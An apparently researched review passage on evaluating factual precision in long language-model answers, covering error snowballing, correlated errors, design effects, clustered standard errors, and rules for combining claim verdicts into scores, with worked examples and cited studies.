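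Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words divided equally between two parts, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when the model divided its words between two parts, for example 85.4% instead of 82.5% for early life and personal life. This fits the explanation, since writing 200 words on each topic requires fewer obscure details than writing 400. However, the experiment does not directly measure what GPT-4o knows.

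A decline of this kind makes later claims more likely to be wrong even if no error causes another. An evaluator who finds more errors towards the end of an answer therefore can't conclude that earlier errors caused them.

### When errors do snowball

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found errors that clearly led to others. The study asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", were often wrong, and then gave reasons to support the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9,677 as the reason. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered that it is not.

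Overall, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications as false when it saw them alone, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Most of these errors therefore came from staying consistent with what the models had already written, not from a lack of knowledge.

The difference between this result and Zhao and colleagues' is probably largely due to the task. A model that wrongly says 9,677 is not prime can't justify that answer without making a second false claim about the number's factors, whereas it can get a birthday wrong without having to say anything else false. Zhang and colleagues chose their questions to provoke false justifications, and only hypothesised that they would also occur in open-ended writing.

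Models that reason before answering by default may be less likely to commit to a wrong answer. When Zhang and colleagues told models to think step by step before answering, the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to at most 10% for prime numbers and 30% for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained a snowballed error.

Dependent errors also occur with ordinary factual questions. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested three models on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In 128 of the 600 responses, the model stated a wrong fact and added at least one claim that built on it. An earlier set of questions, written by the researchers, produced at most one such case, so the frequency depends heavily on the questions asked. Long chains of errors may be more common in research agents, whose later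 steps use the results of earlier ones. In some of the agents that *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) examined, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred early.

### Small models and long answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on errors in long answers. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, answered prompts on a wide range of topics, and a Claude model with web search checked the claims. Chakrabarti then compared how often a claim was unsupported after a supported claim and after an unsupported one. "Mixed" answers in the table contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

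| Parameters | All answers: errors after a supported claim | All answers: errors after an unsupported claim | Mixed answers: errors after a supported claim | Mixed answers: errors after an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 95% | 74% | 80% |
| 1.7 billion | 44% | 84% | 48% | 68% |
| 4 billion | 33% | 75% | 39% | 60% |
| 8 billion | 23% | 65% | 29% | 50% |

The difference between the two error rates is roughly the correlation between neighbouring verdicts. For the largest model, it falls from 0.42 to 0.21 after excluding answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong. Some of the remaining correlation must also reflect the topic, because the remaining answers can still have anywhere from one error in ten claims to nine.

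Chakrabarti concludes that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, because the ratio of the error rate after a wrong claim to the error rate after a correct one rises with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71 in mixed answers. But the difference between the two rates barely changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, and the ratio keeps rising mainly because bigger models make fewer errors after a correct claim.

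In another experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model's word probabilities to steer a weaker model after its first error, which removed 35% to 74% of the later errors. This shows that the later errors were avoidable, but is weaker evidence that the first error caused them, since steering by a more knowledgeable model could also prevent errors unrelated to the first.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also reports that whether later claims are correct depends strongly on whether earlier ones are. It uses long outputs that divide into units with known correct answers. These results are also observational, so differences in task difficulty could explain some of the association.

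### What a whole answer has in common

Zhao and colleagues' statistic could not have detected an effect of the topic. It subtracts x̄, the answer's own error rate, from every value, so it measures only whether errors within an answer occur close together. If a model gets 2% of claims wrong about a famous person and 40% wrong about an obscure one, and the errors are scattered at random within each biography, the autocorrelation is about zero. But learning that one claim is false still makes it much more likely that the biography is of the obscure person, and that other claims in it are false.

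The intraclass correlation includes this kind of dependence. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

ρ = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance within answers)

The correlation between claims in the same answer, ρ, is 0 if every answer has the same chance of error and 1 if every answer is either entirely true or entirely false. Suppose half of a model's answers have an expected precision of 99.5% and the other half 80.5%. The average is 90%, and the variance between answers is 0.095², or about 0.009. The total variance of a true-or-false verdict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so ρ, the ratio of the two variances, is about 0.1.

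No study seems to have published an intraclass correlation for the factual claims in long answers. Chakrabarti comes closest, reporting how much the log-odds of a claim being supported vary between answers after adjusting for the claim's position. For the general-topic prompts, the standard deviation between answers ranged from 1.09 to 1.67 logits across 11 small and medium-sized open models. Combined with each model's average precision, these figures imply intraclass correlations of roughly 0.17 to 0.33.

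The same calculation for biographies gives about 0.18 to 0.54, but those estimates come from only 64 prompts, so they are less certain. All of these models were also much less accurate than GPT-4o. A model with 90% precision and a standard deviation of 1.2 logits would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.13. Assuming 0.1 for an accurate model therefore seems reasonable, though possibly a little low. Any value calculated from automatic verdicts also includes the checker's correlated errors.

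### Which items are linked?

An intraclass correlation gives one number for all the claims in an answer, while Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals, can show which pairs are linked. Q3 is usually close to zero for benchmarks made of separate questions. On HellaSwag, which tests whether models can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found an average Q3 of 0.004, with about 1% of pairs above 0.20.

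Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, applied Q3 to the criteria in rubrics, such as facts a response should include or mistakes it should avoid. They treated each of the 48 responses to a prompt as an examinee, which avoids the shortage of examinees when an evaluator has only a dozen models to compare. They fitted a model with a single quality score per response, then simulated verdicts in which the criteria were independent once quality was known. They used these simulations to set a threshold that would flag 5% of pairs of criteria by chance.

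On average across four datasets, 5.9% of the real pairs exceeded the threshold in the positive direction, which suggests that the two criteria in each of those pairs partly measure the same thing. Another 8.1% exceeded it in the negative direction, meaning that responses that did better than expected on one criterion tended to do worse on the other. This might happen if one criterion rewards detail and the other rewards brevity.

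The positive links were concentrated among pairs of criteria with similar wording. Of the most similar pairs, 18.5% were redundant, compared with 11.2% in the simulated data. Of the least similar pairs, 3.7% were redundant in both. The effect was largest for medical prompts, where 23.5% of the most similar pairs were redundant, compared with 11.6% in the simulation.

These percentages describe grading criteria, so they are not estimates for the factual claims in biographies. Every response receives a verdict on every criterion, whereas only some biographies of Ada Holm would mention how she paid for the institute. An evaluator could still use the same design with a list of reference facts, by collecting 48 biographies of Holm and recording which facts each one states correctly. The result for similar wording also suggests comparing the wording of claims as a quick first check for links. For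 example, "Holm won the Lindqvist Prize" and "Holm won the Lindqvist Prize for her research on glaciers" share most of their words.

### From correlation to margin of error

The design effect converts an intraclass correlation into a loss of precision. Suppose an answer has m claims, each verdict has variance σ², and any two verdicts in the answer have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average, a formula that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) also uses:

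variance of the average = (σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the claims were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ m, so the expression in square brackets is the design effect. Averaging over many independent answers of the same length does not change the design effect.

With 100 answers of 30 claims each and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 3,000 claims are worth 3,000 ÷ 3.9, or about 770 independent ones. If precision is 90%, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

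1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 3,000) = 1.1 percentage points

Multiplying by √3.9 raises this to 2.1 points. The next table shows how the result depends on the assumed correlation.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3,000 | ±1.1 points |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1,224 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 769 | ±2.1 points |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 441 | ±2.8 points |
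| 0.3 | 9.7 | 309 | ±3.3 points |

Even a weak correlation matters when answers are long, because the design effect multiplies it by the number of other claims in the answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number of observations in a group can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, an answer of any length is worth fewer than ten independent claims. Doubling the length of the 100 answers would reduce the margin of error only from 2.1 to 2.0 points, while doubling the number of answers would reduce it to 1.5.

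When answers differ in length, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average number of claims for m. This works if the lengths are similar. But if half the answers have 10 claims and half have 50, and the evaluator pools all the claims, the long answers contribute most of the claims and most of the dependence. The design effect is then 5.2, while using the average of 30 claims gives 3.9.

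The number of equivalent claims is also an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions against using it in formulas for independent yes/no results as if it were a count of actual observations. Evaluators should be especially careful when precision is close to 100%, where the simple formula for the margin of error works poorly anyway.

### Error bars without an assumed correlation

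An evaluator who has the verdicts can calculate the margin from them directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists use for grouped data. Let s be 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, s̄ the average over all n claims, and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

clustered SE² = SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

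where the sum covers every ordered pair of different claims in the same answer. If two claims are both supported or both unsupported, their product is positive and the error grows. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' autocorrelation, the formula subtracts the overall average and not the answer's own, so it includes the effect of the topic.

Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models on three tests with grouped questions. In DROP and RACE-H, groups of questions share a reading passage. In MGSM, each math problem appears in ten languages. The last column of the table is the intraclass correlation that the two standard errors would imply if all groups in a test were the same size.

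| Test | Questions per group | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |

Ignoring how questions are grouped by passage would make DROP's margin of error three times too narrow but would hardly affect RACE-H's, because RACE-H has a weaker correlation and far fewer questions per passage.

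FActScore and VeriScore need even less calculation, because they score each answer and then average over answers. An evaluator can get the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the answers' scores by the square root of the number of answers. Each score already reflects any dependence between the claims in that answer. This method assumes that the answers are independent, which may not hold if several prompts concern the same topic. LongFact's prompts cover only 38 topics, so it may be safer to treat each topic as a group.

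Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and Miller's formula does not correct for this. A common remedy is to multiply the squared standard error by G ÷ (G − 1), where G is the number of groups, and to replace 1.96 with the slightly larger value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Together, these changes widen the margin of error by about 2% with 100 groups and 10% with 20.

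### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Obscure topics usually lower every model's score, so much of the variation between answers cancels out when two models respond to the same prompts. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the models on each question and finding the standard error of those differences. For long answers, whose claims rarely match one to one, the natural unit is the difference in precision on each prompt. The standard error of the average difference is

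SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts. Suppose each model has a margin of 2.1 points and their average precision differs by 2.5 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a margin of 3.0 points for the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. If r is 0.5, pairing reduces the margin to 2.1 points, and the difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

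Miller reports a one-third reduction in variance for an example with a correlation of 0.5, but this appears to be an arithmetic slip, since the formula gives one half. Miller's estimate of the number of independent questions a test needs to detect a three-point difference would then fall from 969 to about 730.

Evaluators should also use the design effect differently when models answer the same prompts. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses gave only as much information about an overall rate as 407 independent ones. However, the shared prompts made comparisons between the models more precise, so widening the margin of error for those comparisons by the same design effect would have been a mistake.

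When two models are compared, the margin of error depends on whether the differences between their scores are correlated within groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated this correlation for models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the models ranked third and fourth, the intraclass correlation of the differences was only 0.0002. The design effect was still 1.19 because each subject has hundreds of questions. Telling the two models apart would have taken about 40,000 questions.

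Refusals complicate paired comparisons of factual precision because FActScore averages only over the prompts that a model answers, so the comparison has to leave out every prompt that either model declined. If one model declines mostly obscure topics, the remaining prompts are easier, and the comparison doesn't measure the other model's performance on the topics that the first declined.

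## How can verdicts on dependent claims be combined into one score?

Evaluators who agree on every verdict can still give an answer different scores, because they can combine the verdicts in different ways. The answer about Ada Holm makes six claims. Three are false: the claim that she won the Lindqvist Prize and two claims that depend on it. Depending on how evaluators combine the six verdicts, the answer can score anything from 0% to 75%.

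| Rule | What it measures | Calculation for Holm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | The share of claims that are true | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Count an error once | How many separate mistakes the model made | 3 of 4, leaving out claims 4 and 6 | 75% |
| Average over bundles | How well the answer treats each topic | Birth 2/2, prize 0/3, institute 1/1 | 67% |
| Require true ancestors | The share of claims that are true and rest only on true claims | 3 of 6 | 50% |
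| All-correct rule | Whether the answer is free of errors | Fails | 0% |

### Counting claims, mistakes or topics

The plain mean of the verdicts is factual precision. It suits someone who will use the claims one at a time, for instance to fill in a database, where each false entry does harm on its own. A model can raise it by padding its answer with obvious truths. Adding two about Norway would lift the Holm answer to 5/8, or 63%.

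Counting an error once means leaving out every claim that has a false ancestor, which is a false parent, a false parent of a parent, and so on:

score = true claims ÷ (all claims − claims with a false ancestor)

This rule rewards elaboration. Suppose a model makes ten unconnected claims, eight of them true, and scores 80%. It then adds two details to each claim, and each detail is true exactly when its claim is true. The answer gains 16 true claims, while the rule excludes the four details attached to false claims. The score rises to 24/26, or 92%, although the answer now contains six false claims instead of two. The plain mean would stay at 80%.

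Averaging over bundles treats each group of linked claims as a unit, like a testlet in an exam. The evaluator calculates precision within each bundle and averages the results, so the prize counts as one topic out of three however many details the model invents about it. Claim 6 is hard to place because it concerns both the prize and the institute. Putting it with the prize gives 2/2, 0/3 and 1/1, an average of 67%. Putting it with the institute gives 2/2, 0/2 and 1/2, an average of 50%. Merging the two topics because claim 6 connects them gives 2/2 and 1/4, an average of 63%.

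A model can inflate its bundled score by mentioning more topics and making one safe claim about each. If "Norway is in Europe" counts as its own bundle, adding it raises the Holm answer's score from 67% to 75%, but it would raise the plain mean only from 50% to 57%.

### Carrying an error forward

School examiners face the same problem when one part of a question uses the result of another. *Physics* (2022), a set of marking principles from the Scottish Qualifications Authority, gives an example in which a 450 kg car accelerates from rest to 15 metres per second in 9.0 seconds. Part (a) asks for the acceleration and part (b) for the force. A candidate divides by 5.0 instead of 9.0, gets an acceleration of 3.0 m/s² instead of 1.7, and receives one mark out of three. In part (b) the candidate multiplies 450 by 3.0, answers 1,400 newtons instead of the correct 750, and still receives all three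 marks.

*Marking and improving student outcomes in AO2-focused questions* (2019), from the English exam board AQA, gives the general rule that an error in a structured question "should be penalised once only". But it expects examiners to need this rule mostly in calculations, and it advises question writers to leave few opportunities for errors to carry forward.

The practice has limits. If the question paper supplies the value needed for part (b), SQA requires candidates to use it. SQA also distinguishes a wrong final answer from a wrong intermediate value. In a question about the International Space Station, one sample candidate uses the wrong radius for the Earth and loses two marks for it in each of parts (a) and (b).

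Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* allows errors to carry forward only for marks that the mark scheme labels as allowing it. It also defines "M marks". A student who misses an M mark cannot score any of the marks that depend on it. The board can therefore decide whether a mistake affects later marks based on what the question is meant to test.

The argument for carrying errors forward is that repeated penalties exaggerate one mistake. The candidate in the car question knew how to calculate a force, and part (b) was testing that. Similarly, if a model had invented Holm's prize but had not given a reason for it or a use for the money, its precision would have been 3/4. The two extra details lower it to 3/6, although the model may have made only one mistake.

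The argument against this is that each false consequence misleads the reader. Nobody will use the exam candidate's 1,400 newtons, but someone who asks a language model for the force might choose a tow rope based on the answer. The candidate's later step also shows that they can apply a formula correctly, whereas there is no correct way to work out why Holm won a prize that she didn't win. Giving claims 4 and 6 full credit, as SQA does for part (b), would raise the score to 5/6, or 83%, but leaving them out seems easier to defend.

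A biography also has little in common with a calculation. SQA tells examiners to read the whole response to an open-ended question and mark it holistically, and AQA has them judge the overall quality of extended answers. The way exams mark calculations is therefore a better precedent for scoring a model's mathematics than its biographies.

### Keeping a claim only if its ancestors hold

A stricter approach is to count a claim only if it and everything it depends on are true. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, developed this idea for mathematical solutions. They call an ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₙ coherently factual if

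every yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and a body of accepted facts

They leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

As a scoring rule, this gives Holm 3/6, the same as the plain mean, because both claims that depend on the prize are false. The two rules differ when a checker makes inconsistent judgements. If it rejected the claim about the prize but accepted claim 6 because a web page mentioned the institute, the plain mean would rise to 4/6, while the rule requiring true ancestors would still give 3/6.

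Rubin-Toles and colleagues use the idea to filter answers before anyone reads them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 splits a solution into claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to those that depend on it.
2. GPT-4 writes five more solutions to the same problem. Claims that rarely reappear get a high risk score. In one version, the score also takes into account the risk of the claims that depend on them.
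3. For each possible threshold, a program keeps the claims whose risk is no higher than the threshold, then removes any claim that has lost an ancestor.
4. Using problems that people have marked, the program chooses a threshold that leaves the desired share of answers coherently factual, and applies it to new problems.

The last step is an example of conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses marked examples to control the error rate on new ones. With n marked problems and a permitted error rate of α, it guarantees that

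1 − α ≤ P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1)

With 50 marked problems and α = 10%, the probability lies between 90% and 92%. The lower limit holds even if the graphs are poor, as long as the new problems are of the same kind as the marked ones. The upper limit, which keeps the filter from being needlessly strict, depends on valid graphs and on the assumption that every unfiltered answer contains an error.

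On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the filter made about 90% of answers coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of their claims. An older filter that judged each claim separately missed its targets under this definition. In one solution, it deleted one of two expressions for the slope of a line but kept the next step, which set the two expressions equal.

Keeping the ancestors also made the filtered answers more useful. GPT's original error rate was 28%. Rubin-Toles and colleagues then had it complete its own filtered solutions. At the strictest setting, the error rate fell to 10% with the graph-based filter but only to 26% with the older filter. At the loosest setting, the rates were 14% and 19%.

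A model could score well under this rule by making claims that depend on each other as little as possible. "She won the Lindqvist Prize" and "She founded an institute" have no arrow between them, so an error in one doesn't affect the other. The definition also accepts irrelevant claims as long as they are true, so padding a response with them can raise its score here too.

### How reliable are machine-made graphs?

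*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) includes a prompt with a five-step solution for the zeroes of x² + 2x + 15. The third step wrongly factors the expression as (x + 3)(x − 5), the fourth concludes that the zeroes are −3 and 5, and the fifth gives their sum as 2. The prompt has the model draw a graph with arrows between the steps, even though the reasoning is wrong. An evaluator can then trace the errors in the fourth and fifth steps to the factoring in the third. The plain mean for this solution is 2/5, and counting the three false claims as one error gives 2/3.

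Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten graphs generated by GPT-4o and ten by Llama 3.1 70B. All ten GPT-4o graphs met their definition of usable, and needed 1.8 changes on average to match the ideal graph. Only four of Llama's were usable, and they needed 10.7 changes on average. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, so even GPT-4o might often produce unusable graphs. GPT-4o also had trouble with long solutions. Current models would probably do better, but an evaluator would need to check this on the kind of text being scored.

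The graphs for FActScore's biographies made no sense and contained cycles, in which two claims each depend on the other, so neither can be the root of an error. Rubin-Toles and colleagues explain that biographies have no inherent direction. This is true of most pairs of claims, such as a birthplace and a birth year, but the answer about Holm contains three real dependencies. It might work better to ask the model only whether one claim presupposes another, and to expect most claims to have no parent.

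### What stricter targets cost

The method's 2026 successors are mainly designed to delete fewer true claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that the original filter removes up to 60% of true claims when the target is above 90%. One cause is that the risk score penalises unusual reasoning. In one example, the filter deleted all 12 steps of a correct solution because it used Vieta's formulas, a valid technique that rarely appeared in the model's other attempts.

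Hittesdorf and colleagues train a risk score on up to 30 features, including a claim's position and its connections in the graph. Their version kept nine of the 12 steps. With a target of 97% on MATH, it kept an average of 1.76 claims per problem instead of 0.73. But the average solution had 7.3 claims, so raising the share of entirely correct solutions from 81% before filtering to about 97% meant deleting roughly three quarters of the content.

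*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* applies the threshold during generation and stops the model when the risk gets too high. The paper distinguishes two targets: a "no-false" answer, which contains no false claims, as under the all-correct rule, and a "no-miss" answer, which contains every true claim but may include some false ones. For Holm, a no-false answer could mention only her birth and the institute, while a no-miss answer would have to include these facts but could also mention the prize.

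On general-knowledge questions with a 90% target, the no-false version kept 25% of the claims. The no-miss version kept 90% and left an average of about 0.5 false claims per answer. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) extends the guarantee of coherent factuality to scientific text that a model corrects as it writes.

### Weighting claims by importance

None of the rules so far takes account of how much a claim matters. A weighted mean does:

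score = Σ wᵢvᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false, and wᵢ is its weight. The simplest weighting gives important claims a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a set of metrics called VITAL. A language model labels each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. Vital precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. A stricter version applies the all-correct rule to the vital claims alone.

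The score now depends on the question. If the user asked which prize Holm won and why, claims 3 and 4 are vital and the answer scores 0%. If the user asked where and when she was born, the same answer scores 100%.

To test the metrics, Wanner and colleagues collected GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 questions. Some questions had a single answer, and others were open-ended, such as requests for a biography. They then had GPT-4o make two altered copies of each answer, one that left out the most important fact and one that falsified it. For example, one falsified copy described the Apache leader Geronimo as a Sioux.

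| Answers | FActScore | Vital precision | Answers with an unsupported vital claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer, original | 82.6% | 72.8% | 45.0% |
| Single-answer, key fact removed | 82.8% | 72.2% | 42.2% |
| Single-answer, key fact falsified | 76.6% | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| Open-ended, original | 83.6% | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| Open-ended, key fact removed | 83.6% | 82.9% | 45.5% |
| Open-ended, key fact falsified | 78.8% | 75.4% | 73.8% |

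For single-answer questions, falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by six points and vital precision by 24 points. These answers averaged 22 claims, only four of them vital, so FActScore's plain mean diluted the error. The dilution grew with length, as FActScore for the falsified answers was around 60% after the first few claims and rose as more claims followed.

VITAL helped much less with open-ended questions, where the model labelled 11 of 29 claims as vital. When the request is for a biography, it isn't clear whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. The strict version is also hard to interpret, because it failed 45% of the unaltered single-answer responses. GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose which fact to alter, labelled the claims and checked them, so VITAL might be less sensitive to errors that GPT-4o didn't introduce.

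Neither kind of precision detected the missing facts. A model could therefore raise its vital precision by avoiding the question, and could invent background details without penalty. Wanner and colleagues address evasion with a separate recall score, the share of vital reference facts that the answer includes. For single-answer questions, removing the key fact lowered recall from 52% to 27%.

The VITAL paper also tests weights that fall steadily from the most important claim to the least. VITAL itself doesn't use them because they assume that each claim matters strictly more than the next, which is seldom true. The paper leaves open the question of where weights should come from.

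### Weighting claims by harm

A claim can be unimportant to the question and still be dangerous. In an answer about the history of aspirin, a wrong dose mentioned in passing could hurt someone.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. If an evaluator rated the false claim about Holm's funding moderately harmful and gave every other claim a weight of 1, her answer would score 3/13, or 23%. The benchmark's developers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, which doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

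If only false statements counted against a model, it could improve its score by avoiding serious topics. NOHARM prevents this by also counting a harm when a model fails to recommend something the patient needs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looks for risky wording in medical answers, such as instructions to change a dose, and gives each phrase a manually chosen weight. A model could lower its risk score by rewording the same bad advice. The paper recommends using the score to compare models and cautions against using it to detect false statements.

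### The all-correct rule and the length of answers

The all-correct rule suits an answer that someone will publish or act on without checking, but it penalises length heavily. If each claim is true with probability p and errors are independent, the share of n-claim answers that pass is

share fully correct = pⁿ

At 98% precision, 82% of answers with ten claims are fully correct, compared with 36% of answers with 50 claims. A model that writes five times as much looks far less reliable, although each of its claims is just as likely to be true.

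This penalty is smaller when errors cluster in certain answers. Suppose precision is 99.5% on four fifths of topics and 92% on the rest, so the average is still 98%. Then 85% of ten-claim answers and 63% of 50-claim answers are fully correct. An evaluator therefore can't convert between pass rate and precision without knowing how errors cluster.

The easiest way for a model to pass more often is to say less, and an empty answer always passes. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered claims in answers that models had written after several rounds of document search. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require more than one document, 97.2% of GPT-4o mini's answers passed when the target was 95%. But only 10.8% of the answers had any content left after filtering, and 78.5% of those passed.

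Raising the target from 80% to 95% reduced the share of answers with any content left from 79.8% to 10.8%, while the pass rate among those answers rose by less than two percentage points. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from deleting whole answers. The filter worked better for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, where the pass rate among answers with content rose from 78% to 94% and half of the answers still had content. These results come from 60 questions per dataset, with 30 used for testing at a time, so 10.8% is about three answers.

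### Pooling claims or averaging answers

After judging the claims in each answer, the evaluator has to combine the results across answers. Suppose a model gets 9 of 10 claims right in one answer and 30 of 50 in another.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all claims | 39 ÷ 60 | 65% |
| Average the answers | (90% + 60%) ÷ 2 | 75% |

The pooled score is the chance that a claim picked at random from all the text is true, so it makes sense for estimating how much false material a model produces. The average is the precision a reader can expect from an answer picked at random. It makes more sense if each answer goes to a different user and every user matters equally.

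With pooling, a model can raise its score by writing more about subjects it knows well. If the first answer grew to 50 claims with the same 90% precision, the pooled score would rise from 65% to 75%, while the average would stay at 75%. With averaging, the model gains most by writing very little about difficult subjects. Cutting the second answer to one safe claim would raise the average from 75% to 95%, because that claim would count as much as the ten in the other answer.

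## How much do these choices change scores and the ranking of models?

The way an evaluator combines verdicts can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose models A and B each write ten answers with ten claims each. A makes ten errors, all in one answer, and B makes eight, each in a different answer.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 90% | 92% |
| Answers without an error | 90% | 20% |
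| True claims, counting an error once | 90% to 99% | 92% |

B scores two points higher on claims, and A scores 70 points higher on error-free answers. A's score in the last row depends on whether the ten errors in its bad answer are related. If the first claim invented a naval career for someone and the other nine described that career, the rule leaves out those nine and A scores 90/91, or 99%. If the errors are unrelated, A stays at 90%.

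How often answers contain an error depends on three things:

share of answers with an error = claims per answer × share of claims that are wrong ÷ errors per flawed answer

For A this is 10 × 10% ÷ 10 = 10%, and for B it is 10 × 8% ÷ 1 = 80%. The ranking can reverse because one model's errors are concentrated in fewer answers, as here, or because one model writes longer answers. B's higher claim precision also means little with only ten answers per model, since a single bad answer lowered A's precision by ten points.

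### OpenAI's two measures

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, compares four models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. The models are the reasoning and fast versions of GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main) and their predecessors, o3 and GPT-4o. A grading model, also with web access, looked for factual errors and classed them as minor or major. The report gives the share of claims with an error of either kind and the share of answers with at least one major error. The first three columns of figures come from OpenAI, and the last is calculated from them.

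| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when scored by claims, but slightly less accurate when scored by answers. This could be because o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer and GPT-4o about 7.8, which gave o3 more chances to make an error. These figures assume that OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers. The order could also flip if a larger share of o3's errors were major, because the score by answers ignores minor errors.

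Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. If the models answered different prompts, an evaluator would need about 6,600 answers from each to distinguish 22.0% from 20.6%. Distinguishing 12.7% from 12.9% of claims would take about 45,000 answers from each, assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.1. Using the same prompts for both models might halve these numbers. OpenAI's description of the test gives neither the number of answers nor a margin of error, so it seems safest to treat o3 and GPT-4o as tied on both measures.

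The other gaps are much larger, and the order is the same on both measures, but the size of the improvement differs. According to OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking's rate of wrong claims was 65% lower than o3's, while its rate of answers with a major error was 78% lower. For gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. A company could advertise the larger number in each pair without saying anything false.

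The grader also adds uncertainty. People who independently checked its claims agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed. That is reassuring about the grader's strictness, but human raters would have produced different percentages.

Changing the prompts and the model's access to the web had a much larger effect than changing the unit. OpenAI also tested the models on prompts from LongFact and FActScore, using o3 to list the relevant claims and check them in batches of ten. The checker received the original prompt and the whole answer with each batch, which let it resolve pronouns. On FActScore's biographies without browsing, OpenAI found that 24.2% of o3's claims were wrong, versus 5% to 7% for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. On ChatGPT prompts with browsing, o3 and GPT-4o had scored almost the same.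 Browsing explains much of the difference, since OpenAI reports that o3's error rate on the same biography prompts was only 5.7% when it could search.

### The same model, four months later

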